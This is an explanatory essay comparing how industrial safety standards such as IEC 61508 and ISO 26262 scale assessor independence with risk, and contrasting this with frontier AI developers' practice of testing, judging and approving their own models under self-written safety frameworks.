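# Developer self-assessment and independent assessment: safety standards compared with frontier AI frameworks

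## The dispute and the roles it concerns

Independent safety assessment means that someone other than the builder of a hazardous system judges the evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Standards for industrial control systems, road vehicles and aircraft call for it in some form, and call for the assessor to be more independent of the builder as the possible harm grows. The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have mostly made that judgement themselves. Engineers, policy researchers and the companies disagree about whether this is good enough, partly because they use words like "testing", "audit" and "third party" for quite different jobs.

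A chemical plant shows the older arrangement. If a pressure vessel could burst, the plant fits a protective shutdown system with a sensor that measures the pressure, a controller that detects when it is too high, and a valve that opens to relieve it. The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. In an example from the commission's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022), the valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. The engineers who build the system test it, but the plant may not start on their results alone. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, requires an assessor to examine the evidence before anyone introduces the hazard. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry body, describes the usual process. The assessor prepares a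 plan and a checklist, the project team collects its evidence, and the assessor checks it clause by clause before recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's summary of the rules, how separate the assessor must be from the project depends on how reliable the shutdown system has to be.

A frontier model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. This is one of the three dangers that appear most often in AI companies' safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. The developer writes down the level of ability it would consider dangerous, then chooses and runs tests for that ability. Its own staff judge whether the model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are adequate. If they are satisfied,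 the developer releases the model. Outside testers may take part, mostly because the developer has agreed to it, but the developer still makes the final judgement.

### Five roles

Both cases involve five jobs. The first is building the system. The second is testing it, which means measuring what it does by a set procedure. The third is judging whether the evidence, including test results, shows that the system is adequately safe. The fourth is approving release, which means permitting a plant to start up or letting people use a model. The fifth is supervising those who judge, to check that they are competent and their judgements are trustworthy.

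Testing and judging are the two roles that people most often confuse. A tester can report how many virology questions a model answered correctly. It takes judgement, not further testing, to decide whether those were the right questions, whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, and whether the score is low enough to permit release. The international vocabulary for this field, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), usually known as ISO/IEC 17000, also separates these steps. It defines testing as determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure. It uses separate terms for considering whether that work was suitable and adequate ("review") and for the conclusion about whether the object meets its requirements ("decision").

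Assessment and approval can also be done by different parties. The assessor at the chemical plant makes a recommendation, which the 61508 Association describes as feedback for senior management. An assessor can therefore be entirely separate from the project and still lack the power to keep the plant shut. Elsewhere, a regulator may both review the evidence and grant or refuse the licence.

Supervision attracts the least attention. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, does some of it. HSE's guidance page *Functional safety* gives IEC 61511 as the benchmark for process plants, and its *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* directs HSE's assessors to compare a chemical site's protective measures with that standard or an equivalent. The assessors consider enforcement if a site lacks a shutdown system it ought to have.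 But the regime is looser than an outsider might expect, because HSE sometimes accepts a company's own standard as the equivalent. IEC 61508 also calls for evidence that assessors are competent without requiring anyone to accredit them, as the certification company exida points out.

A frontier developer typically builds, tests, judges and approves its own models. All twelve published company policies that METR compared address accountability, but METR describes these provisions as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms", which falls some way short of a supervisor with powers.

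### Functional safety and its vocabulary

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. It covers a sensor and valve that must act in time, but not a thick vessel wall that protects people passively. IEC expresses the benefit as a reduction in how often an accident happens. If a hazard would kill one person about once in 10 years, a protective function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes that about once in 800 years, without making the accident less severe. IEC 61508 grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how much risk reduction they must deliver. The pressure-vessel valve, with a required factor of 150, falls in SIL 2.

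Such a function can fail because hardware wears out, but also because engineers write the wrong specification, leave out a function or make a software error. IEC gives this second group, called systematic failures, as the reason for having integrity levels. It cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases and design and implementation in 15%. The sample is too small to rely much on the exact percentages. Still, a system built correctly to a bad specification will pass tests based on that specification.

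This is why the standards distinguish verification from assessment. Verification means confirming, from objective evidence, that a piece of work meets its requirements. The developer's own staff usually do this at every stage, by checking, inspection or testing. Validation is the corresponding check on the finished system. IEC 61508 defines functional safety assessment as an "investigation, based on evidence, to judge the functional safety achieved". According to the 61508 Association, an assessor looks for evidence that verification was effective, and also asks whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient for the intended level of safety. In the association's experience, the most serious failings tend to be in areas that the project never addressed, so there are no test results to examine.

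In functional safety, an audit is narrower than an assessment. Auditors check whether people follow the planned procedures and whether those procedures suit their purpose, but they do not judge whether the system is safe. Assessors use audits as evidence. ISO/IEC 17000 defines an audit more broadly, as any process of gathering information about something and evaluating objectively how far it meets specified requirements. So a claim that someone has "audited" an AI developer could mean that they checked its paperwork or that they examined its models.

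Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets specified requirements. When the provider makes the statement itself, ISO/IEC 17000 calls it a declaration. A developer's published finding that its model stays below the developer's own danger threshold is therefore a declaration, even if the work behind it is careful. Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, defines approval as permission to market or use a product or process for stated purposes or under stated conditions. An authority may rely on a certificate when it gives approval, but the certificate itself does not grant that permission.

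### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in the product. A first-party assessor is the organisation that provides the product, and the standard's examples include designers, owners, investors and promoters. A second-party assessor, such as a purchaser or consumer group, has a user's interest in the product. A third-party assessor is a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

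Under this scheme, an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, so an AI developer does not obtain a third-party assessment merely by hiring another firm. Regulators are among the examples of second parties because they represent the interests of consumers and the public, so a body can be powerful and free of the developer's control without being a third party.

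An assessor can also be "independent" without being third-party. IEC 61508 requires an "independent organization" for some assessments, but Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* explains that a note in the standard lets a company use an internal unit if its management and resources are separate from those responsible for the main development. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the same unit would presumably be first-party, since it belongs to the provider. Anyone who asks for "independent" assessment of AI models should therefore specify which kind of separation they want.

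ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can mean freedom from conflicts of interest. An assessor whom the developer pays but does not control might therefore be independent without being impartial. There are several kinds of independence, and even professionals confuse them. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), a trainer's account of a recent course, reports that most attendees knew they had to perform assessments at set stages, but that the rules on independence remain widely misunderstood.

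### Safety cases and frontier safety frameworks

A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting where it will be used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. The paper sketches an illustrative case for a frontier model, with the objective that the model should have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes the developer's evaluation results and a report from outside testers who attacked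 the model to find weaknesses. The case allows a margin for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that margin. Critics of safety cases in other industries say that they give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review well. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

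A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It typically describes which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them, what safeguards it will then apply, and who inside the company decides. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more have since joined them, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Of those twelve, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. The thresholds the bill refers to are those "used by the large frontier developer", so each company still chooses its own.

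A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. This difference matters for who sets the criteria. A developer can demonstrate that a model complies with its framework by showing that the model is below the framework's thresholds. Buhl and colleagues want the developer's safety case to justify the thresholds too, by explaining why a model below them is safe enough to deploy. The assessor at the chemical plant asks this question about requirements, but a developer that only verifies a model against its own framework has not had to answer it.

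### The question in dispute

Developers in every industry test their own systems, and they could not build a safe shutdown valve or aircraft otherwise. The dispute is over who judges the results, by whose criteria, and with what power. These are separate questions, since a wholly separate assessor may still apply criteria that the developer wrote, and an assessor with excellent criteria may have no way to stop a release.

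Under the frontier frameworks, the developer judges safety by its own thresholds and decides how much outside scrutiny to add. A common defence is that nobody outside these companies has the expertise or computing power to make that judgement. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer write the safety case, because it knows the system best, and that an independent third party review it before a board or regulator decides. Others would leave the judgement to government institutes that test models themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue from the history of safety engineering that technologists may measure a risk, but that society, through its elected representatives and regulators, must decide how much of it to tolerate.

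These positions address different parts of the question, so they conflict less than they seem to. Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on who sets the criteria, and Buhl and colleagues focus mainly on how someone can scrutinise the developer's reasoning. One could accept both positions and still think only the developer can run most of the tests.

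## What makes an assessor independent

Independence is freedom from particular influences on a judgement. The ISO/IEC definition mentions only another party's control or authority, but an assessor whom nobody controls may still own shares in the developer or have helped to build its product. Auditors therefore use longer lists of influences. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the rules for auditing American government programmes. Its 2002 change to those rules, *Amendment No. 3*, called for auditors to be free from personal, external and organisational impairments. These are roughly the auditor's own interests and ties, pressure from outside, and the auditor's place in a hierarchy.

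Auditors must be free of these impairments in appearance as well as in fact. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so the rules address the auditor's circumstances. Under GAO's *Independence*, a later version of the same rules, the test is whether a reasonable and informed third party would conclude that the auditor's objectivity had suffered.

GAO requires auditors to be independent of the party whose work they examine, but not of the party that asks for the audit. If a legislature orders an audit of a government agency, the auditors must be independent of the agency but can answer to the legislature. When an AI developer commissions a review of its own model, it is both parties, so the assessor answers to the organisation it should be independent of.

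### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the verification and validation of software. The IEEE (2005) edition divides independence into three parts. These describe the people who check a developer's work, but they also apply to those who make the final safety judgement, who may be different people.

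Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. IEEE's reason is that people too close to a solution overlook subtle errors. The checkers should also have their own test tools. If they share the developer's, they must first test those tools for faults that could hide faults in the software. NASA's software handbook describes similar layers of independence. The agency reports that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, although its best engineers had worked on both. It credits new tools and new perspectives with finding such problems, but this account comes from NASA's own independent checking programme, which has an interest in the conclusion.

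Managerial independence means a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It chooses which parts of the system to examine, how and when, and reports its findings to the project's managers without the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone other than the developer controls the checkers' budget, so the developer can't cut the work short by moving the money elsewhere.

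An assessor can have some of the three parts of independence without the others. IEEE describes large programmes in which a main contractor builds some of the system and selects the checkers. The checkers have their own staff and a separate budget, but they report to the contractor, which weakens their managerial independence. In what IEEE calls an "integrated" arrangement, a separately managed and funded organisation works alongside the developers and reviews unfinished work. The developers get quick feedback, but the checkers lose some of their fresh perspective. According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require all three parts in full for software whose failure could kill people.

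The AI debate uses "embedded" differently from IEEE. IEEE applies the word to checkers who are the developer's own staff, while an embedded evaluator of AI models is an outsider who works inside the developer, which resembles IEEE's integrated form. The standard has changed since 2005, and IEEE (2017) covers hardware and whole systems. JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook, takes the three parts of independence from the 2012 edition, so they lasted at least until then.

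### Access, release authority and publication

IEEE's three parts of independence concern the checkers' freedom, but don't settle what the checkers may see. IEEE's advice on reused software, whose original documents may be missing, shows why this matters. One option is black-box testing, which means feeding the software inputs and checking its outputs without looking inside. IEEE lists independence among its advantages, but warns that it misses latent errors that don't show up in the outputs. Another option is to review the developer's own test results. These give more insight into the design, but IEEE calls this "not a totally independent analysis", and it is limited to the tests the developer chose to run. Unless the assessor has a right to see the evidence, the most independent method may therefore reveal the least.

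Release authority is also missing. IEEE gives checkers the right to report to the project's managers, but does not require the managers to act on the report. Release authority belongs in the comparison, though it is not strictly a kind of independence, because it determines whether the assessor's judgement protects anyone. Giving the assessor a vote on the developer's release committee is not a good way to supply it. GAO lists voting on an audited body's management committee as a threat to independence, because the auditor would be doing management's job. A rule that forbids release without the assessor's acceptance seems to avoid this problem.

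The right to report that IEEE grants also extends only to the project's managers. GAO's rules for government audit offices go further. They list legal protections that can make such an office independent, including one that bars the audited body from interfering with the findings or with the manner, means or timing of reports. Frontier AI has no settled protection of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

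### Threats to independence

The parts described so far are features of an arrangement. Ethics codes for auditors start from the other end, with the ways in which a person's judgement goes wrong. IESBA, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, names five threats:

- **Self-interest:** the auditor has a stake in the result, for example by owning shares in the client.
- **Self-review:** the auditor judges earlier work of their own, for example by reporting on financial systems that they installed.
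- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic, as may happen to someone who has audited the same client for many years.
- **Intimidation:** pressure deters the auditor from being objective, for example when a client threatens dismissal over a disagreement.
- **Advocacy:** the auditor has promoted the client's position too far to judge it fairly, for example by lobbying for legislation on its behalf.

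IESBA also gives the example of an accountant who feels pressure to agree with a client because the client knows more about the matter. AI developers, too, often know more than the people assessing them. The accountants' code treats this imbalance as a danger to the accountant's judgement, whereas in the AI debate people often cite it as a reason to leave the judgement to the developer.

GAO's list adds bias from political, ideological or social convictions. An evaluator with no connection to any developer could still prejudge an assessment if they were certain that frontier AI will end in catastrophe, or that such fears are absurd.

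A threat to independence does not automatically disqualify an auditor. Under IESBA's code, accountants must remove its cause, decline the work or reduce the threat to an acceptable level, for instance by asking someone outside the team to review the judgement. GAO also requires auditors to consider threats together, because threats that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in combination.

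### The six questions

These parts and threats lead to six questions about any arrangement for judging safety.

1. **Who appoints and pays the assessor?** This decides whether the assessor has financial independence. It also shows who could threaten to replace an assessor after an unwelcome report.
2. **Who sets the criteria?** Technical independence includes forming one's own view of the problem, and an assessor who must use the developer's thresholds can do this only in part. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria.
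3. **What may the assessor see?** The answer could range from the public product to the model's internal workings, training records and staff.
4. **Who reaches the verdict?** If outsiders run the tests but the developer decides what the results mean, the developer is still reviewing its own work.
5. **Can the verdict stop release?** If not, the assessment is advice.
6. **Who may publish the verdict?** If the developer controls publication, the public may hear only of favourable verdicts.

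Managerial independence bears on several of the questions, including who appoints the assessor and what the assessor may examine, so it is not listed as a separate question. It also matters whether each arrangement rests on law, a contract or goodwill. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can decline to renew such a contract.

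### Five hard cases

The table applies the parts of independence to five assessors, in the form each would typically take.

| Assessor | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Access to evidence | Can stop release | Free to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague at the next desk | Slight | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Internal department with its own budget and reporting line | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes | If the company allows it | No |
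| Consultancy hired by the developer | Yes | Depends on contract | No | Depends on contract | No | Depends on contract |
| Expert who left last year and holds shares, now working for another body | Not for past work | Yes | Budget only | Depends on new role | Depends on new role | Depends on new role |
| Separate tester of the public product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A check by a colleague at the next desk is close to IEEE's embedded form of verification, which has minimal independence of every kind. The colleague can see everything and may catch many mistakes, but shares the author's assumptions, manager and deadline. The check is useful verification, but few people would call it independent assessment.

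The internal department is harder to classify because it can be independent of the project team but not of the company. IEEE's main objections to internal checkers are that the development group controls their money, that its members put pressure on them, and that both groups work from the same assumptions. The department's separate budget removes the first objection and its separate reporting line weakens the second, so it is more independent than IEEE's usual internal checkers. But the department and the project team both ultimately report to an executive who is responsible for safety and also wants the product to ship. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, the notice that announced the 2002 amendment, says that internal auditors can be free of organisational impairments but still differ fundamentally from external auditors, because internal auditors are responsible to management and external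 auditors to third parties.

The consultancy brings its own staff and a fresh view, but the developer chooses it, pays it and can drop it. GAO lists undue dependence on income from one client as a self-interest threat, and a small evaluation firm with a handful of large AI companies as customers could easily face it. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These measures would make the dependence visible and make it harder for developers to exploit, but developers would still be paying their auditors, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

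IEEE's criterion for financial independence covers who controls the budget, but not the assessor's own shareholdings. A former employee who still owns shares in the developer could meet it while working for a government body, because the developer would not control the budget. The shares would still give that person a personal stake in the verdict. IESBA forbids members of an assurance team and their immediate families to hold any direct financial interest in the client, however small.

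Its rule on past employment is less absolute. It excludes people who had significant influence over the subject matter during the period the report covers. Earlier service threatens independence to a degree that depends on the person's old position, their new role and the time since they left. Someone who left last year may have helped to train the model under assessment. Selling their shares would end the self-interest, but they would still be reviewing their own work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. This would keep some of the best-qualified people out of the job for a while.

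An assessor who tests the public product meets all three of IEEE's criteria for independence and can usually publish the results, although Brundage and colleagues think that good-faith safety research still needs legal protection. This assessor cannot see how the developer ran its evaluations or whether it withheld bad results. An equally serious limit is that the testing happens after release, too late to inform the release decision. It can also miss models that the developer uses only internally.

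### Independence, competence and transparency

Independence is different from being external, as the internal department and the consultancy show, and it is also different from transparency. A developer that publishes all its test results lets others check its judgement, but the judgement is still its own. An independent assessor may have to keep secrets, and can be free to publish its verdict without being free to publish the evidence. IESBA defends confidentiality on the ground that clients disclose more when they know the information will go no further. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of AI safety and security should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them. They suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

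An assessor must also be competent. IESBA lists competence as a separate principle from objectivity because an accountant can be fair and still not understand the accounts.

Independence achieves little without competence or access. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one model in ten is unsafe and that any assessor would pass 90% of the safe ones. A skilled assessor with good access passes only 10% of the unsafe models, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 1%. Another assessor is equally honest but lacks the skill or access to find most dangers, and passes 80% of the unsafe models. After a pass from this assessor, the chance is (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 9%, so the public learns almost nothing from it. The chance would be the same after a pass from a corrupt assessor who found every danger but let 80% of the unsafe models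 through.

If an outsider with no special access makes a model do something dangerous, and others can repeat it, the finding holds regardless of what the outsider could not see. Testers of public products can therefore disprove a developer's claim that a model is safe much more easily than they can confirm it.

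## How IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 scale independence with risk

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both require a more independent assessor when a failure could do more harm. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Under both standards, a colleague who did not do the work may assess a minor hazard, but the most serious hazards require an assessor under separate management.

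### The assessment that IEC 61508 requires

Clause 8 of Part 1 of IEC 61508 covers functional safety assessment. In IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, the clause requires that one or more people be appointed to judge the functional safety that the system has achieved. It doesn't specify who appoints or pays them, but it requires that they have access to everyone involved in any stage of the work and to all relevant information, hardware and software. They should also assess the tools that the engineers used, such as compilers, because a faulty tool can put errors into a sound design.

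The assessment covers the system from first concept to decommissioning. Assessors may assess phases one at a time or several together, but they must carry out an assessment before the hazard is present. The 61508 Association lists the five stages that IEC 61511 suggests for assessment: after the hazard analysis and specification, after the design, after installation and final validation, after some operating experience, and after a modification or before decommissioning. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the assessment before start-up and the regular ones during operation as mandatory. The two early assessments are optional, but engineers often recommend them because design errors cost more to correct later.

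Many operators plan only the assessment immediately before start-up. The 61508 Association objects that this saves no work and delivers the findings too late to prevent rework. It also puts the assessor in an awkward position, because by then the plant is built and every day of delay costs money.

According to Lundteigen, an assessment typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare and one or two days for the visit and interviews. They spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety requirements. Such a small team can reach a judgement only because the project has already produced and organised the evidence.

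The assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Clause 8 does not specify who receives the recommendation or state that a rejection keeps the plant shut. IEC 61511 comes closer to a veto because, before anyone introduces the hazard, the assessment must confirm, among other things, that the hazard analysis was complete and correct, that the installed system matches its specification, that the project has resolved earlier recommendations, and that employees have been trained. An owner who starts the plant without this confirmation departs from the standard, but the assessor has no power to stop them.

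### Person, department and organisation

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines three degrees of independence, each relative to the phase of work being assessed. An independent person takes no part in that phase's activities and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organisation is separate, in management and other resources, from the organisations responsible for them.

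The lowest degree of independence is quite weak, since a colleague at the next desk could meet it, even one who worked on a different phase of the same project. Only the definition of an independent organisation includes separate management and resources.

These degrees don't correspond neatly to whether the assessor is inside or outside the company. According to IEC guidance reproduced by Omron, some companies must use an outside assessor even to meet the requirement for an independent person or department. For example, if all ten engineers at a firm worked on the design, none of them can assess it independently.

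### The two independence tables

Clause 8 contains two tables because the assessors judge two kinds of work. One table covers the phases around the design: the hazard analysis, the overall safety requirements and the planning that come before it, and the installation, validation, operation, modification and decommissioning that come after. Here the level of independence depends on what would happen if the safety system failed when needed. The published first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), gives the tables the same titles and coverage as the draft. The draft's grading by consequence comes to this:

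| Typical consequence of failure | Minimum assessor for a familiar, simple design | Minimum assessor for a novel or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| C: several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| D: very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

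The other table covers the design and construction of the safety system itself, including its software. By this point the project has given each safety function a SIL, and the SIL sets the level of independence:

| Safety integrity level | Minimum assessor for a familiar, simple design | Minimum assessor for a novel or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
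| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

If one system carries out several safety functions, the function with the highest SIL sets the level for the whole assessment. A controller that performs nine SIL 1 functions and one SIL 3 function therefore needs an assessor with the independence required for SIL 3.

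For consequences B and C, and for SIL 2 and SIL 3, the original tables mark two levels of independence and require the project to pick one. The draft lists five factors that favour the more independent assessor: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a more novel design, more novel technology, and few standardised features. An industry standard may settle the choice. If none does, the company should record its reasons. The assessment plan must state the assessors' level of independence, and both the assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety must approve it, so an assessor who thinks the level is too low can refuse approval.

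Yokogawa describes the two marks as a permitted level and a preferable one, so a department may assess a SIL 3 function but an organisation would be better. The draft is stricter, because a department is "not recommended" once the five factors point to an organisation. If the design is familiar and simple, the standard requires only a department.

The wording of the tables has become firmer, though the grading by SIL has not changed. In the draft, each level was "highly recommended", and a company could use a less independent assessor if it recorded why. Yokogawa's version of the SIL table, taken from the 2010 edition, uses "minimum required" and "insufficient" for the same cells.

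The two tables can require different levels of independence for the same installation. Suppose that an explosion would kill several people, but a relief valve and a blast wall already provide much of the protection, so the electronic shutdown function needs only SIL 2. An independent person could assess the design of a simple shutdown function, but the hazard analysis would still need an independent department because it concerns several deaths. The stricter requirement for the hazard analysis seems right, because if the analysis overestimates the blast wall's protection, the SIL will be too low, and everyone who later checks the design against that SIL will miss the mistake. Grading independence by consequence also works when nobody can calculate a failure rate, as is usual with AI models.

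Both tables rely on the company's own analysis to set the consequence category and the SIL, so a company that underrates a hazard also gets a less independent assessor. Under the draft, companies are to define the consequence categories by good practice in their industry, which limits this problem but doesn't prevent it.

### Confirmation measures in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has three "confirmation measures" for checking a vehicle system. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, part of a series on electronic parking brakes, explains how they differ in the 2018 edition.

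A **confirmation review** examines one important document, such as the hazard analysis, safety plan, safety concept or safety case. The reviewer checks whether it is correct, complete, consistent and adequate against the requirements of ISO 26262. A **functional safety audit** examines the process, checking whether the team carried out the activities in its safety plan and had good reasons for leaving any out. Only the **functional safety assessment** judges whether the car's safety mechanisms are suitable and effective, drawing on the reviews and audit.

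The project must plan the assessment by the start of system-level development, carry it out progressively and finish it before release for production. Teams may combine all three measures on simpler projects.

Four levels describe how separate the person doing the check must be:

- **I0:** the project should carry out the check, and if it does, someone other than the person responsible for the work must do it.
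- **I1:** the project must carry out the check, again using a different person.
- **I2:** the checker must come from another team and report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the checker must come from another department or organisation that is independent of the department responsible for the work in management, resources and release authority.

The required level of independence rises with the ASIL, which runs from A to D. As practitioners usually summarise the 2018 table, the functional safety assessment has no requirement at ASIL A, and needs I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The audit follows the same pattern. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every ASIL. This partly closes the gap in IEC 61508, because a team that underrates its own hazard still has that rating reviewed at the highest level of independence.

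The reference to release authority in I3 separates the assessor from whoever can release the product, so that the manager who wants to ship the brake does not also direct the person judging it. It does not give the assessor the power to stop production.

ISO 26262's I3 falls between the two highest degrees of independence in IEC 61508. A different department is enough, as at the middle level of IEC 61508, but that department must have the separate management and resources that IEC 61508 requires of an independent organisation.

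### A SIL 3 shutdown function

Suppose a chemical reactor could overheat and burst, probably killing several people. To prevent this, an automatic function must cut off the feed and open a vent. The owner analyses the risk and concludes that the function must make the accident 2,000 times less frequent. For functions that rarely act, SIL 3 covers reductions by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so this function is SIL 3.

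The hazard could kill several people, which puts it in consequence C, where both tables give the same choice between an independent department and an independent organisation. The company has built four such reactors with the same valves and controller, and it can record that experience as its reason for choosing a department. The assessor can then come from its central safety department, which had no part in the project. If the reactor used a new chemical process and an unfamiliar controller, the company would need an independent organisation.

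The project's engineers and suppliers test the controller at the factory, simulate high pressures after installation, and check that the feed stops and the vent opens. The assessor examines their results, but also looks for problems the tests could not reveal. According to the 61508 Association, assessors commonly find gaps in the specification, which may not state how quickly the function must respond, how often the process will need it, or what it should do when it detects its own fault. If this reactor's specification gives no response time, the vent could pass every test and still open too late.

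The assessor might then recommend qualified acceptance, on condition that the project team sets a response time and tests against it before start-up. The owner's senior management receives this recommendation and decides whether to start the reactor. The owner can hire others to do the assessment but, as Yokogawa notes, keeps the final responsibility. Clause 8 does not require the report to be sent to a regulator or published.

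### An ASIL D braking function

Suppose a supplier is developing an electronic brake whose failure could leave a car unable to stop on a motorway. ISO 26262 grades hazards by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the driver could keep control. Its team gives this failure the worst rating on all three, which makes it ASIL D.

The supplier's engineers test the software, the controller and the complete brake. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, describes the checks that follow. Project members review each other's documents for compliance with the standard. Auditors, who might come from the quality department, examine whether the team followed its processes. The assessor then judges whether the brake achieves functional safety, relying heavily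 on the reviews and the audit. At ASIL D, both the auditor and the assessor need I3 independence, so neither could come from a quality department that answers to the head of brake development.

An assessor from the supplier's corporate safety department could qualify, but the supplier would have to check all three kinds of separation. Management isn't separate if the assessor reports to the head of brake development. Resources aren't separate if the brake project pays for the assessor's hours and can cut them. Release authority isn't separate if the executive who signs off the brake for production also directs the assessor's work. The assessor would fail I3 if any one of the three were missing.

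ZVEI says the assessor should recommend acceptance only if convinced that the project has met all the standard's objectives. Meeting the individual requirements is evidence of this, but the assessor also considers the state of the art and general engineering knowledge. The developer did not write these criteria.

The car manufacturer, as a second party, will probably scrutinise the work too. It can refuse the brake, which the assessor cannot do. But it also has a launch date to meet, which could weaken its scrutiny.

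### Testing by developers and assessment by insiders

Under both standards, the developer runs most of the tests on a safety-critical system, although the standards are often summarised as requiring an outside body to test it before release. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 requires a verification plan for every phase, but leaves industry standards to set how independent the verifiers must be, which may depend on the project's size, complexity and novelty. Clause 8 covers the judgement of functional safety, so its tables do not apply to these tests.

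The third edition of IEC 61508 may extend independence levels from assessment to verification, validation and audit, as IEC's 2025 draft does. The new edition's definitions, which IEC circulated for a vote in February 2025, include new entries on levels of independence and on artificial intelligence as a class of software. Even under such rules, a developer could presumably run its own tests if it separated the testers from the designers.

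The assessor doesn't have to come from an outside company. A note in clause 8 of IEC 61508 lets a sufficiently separate internal unit count as an independent organisation, even at SIL 4. An internal department can also meet I3 in ISO 26262, so a large car maker can assess an ASIL D brake without hiring an outside assessor.

Outside assessment is common in practice. Lundteigen says that external companies often carry out assessments at process plants, and that manufacturers often get third-party certification for their equipment and manuals. Her example is ABB's safety controller, which the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified. Few companies have an internal unit with its own management, budget and experts, and hiring such expertise may be cheaper than maintaining it.

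Assessment companies tend to describe outside assessment as if IEC 61508 required it. Intertek says that higher SILs call for assessment independent of the development organisation, and offers its own services for SIL 3 and above. The standard's tables are less strict. An independent department is enough for a familiar SIL 3 design, and an organisation within the same company may qualify for a novel one. Intertek has a commercial interest in the stricter reading, but it plausibly explains that independence increases with risk because greater risk calls for stronger protection against confirmation bias as well as technical error. An internal assessor with separate management gives some of that protection, although rejecting a design still costs the assessor's own company money.

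### Why companies comply

Neither standard is law in itself. IEC describes its standards as recommendations for international use. For the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, it provided no mark of approval and accepted no responsibility for equipment declared to comply. The pressure to follow the standards comes from safety law, liability and customers.

Owners of hazardous plants have a legal duty to protect people from harm, and in most developed countries they face severe penalties for negligence. The 61508 Association presents the assessment as evidence that an owner has been diligent. It notes that two simpler machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, do not explicitly require an assessment, but managers will still need some equivalent review because the regulator will want evidence that they control the risks. Lundteigen adds that authorities can keep products off the market or stop operations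 when companies cannot show that their systems are safe and compliant.

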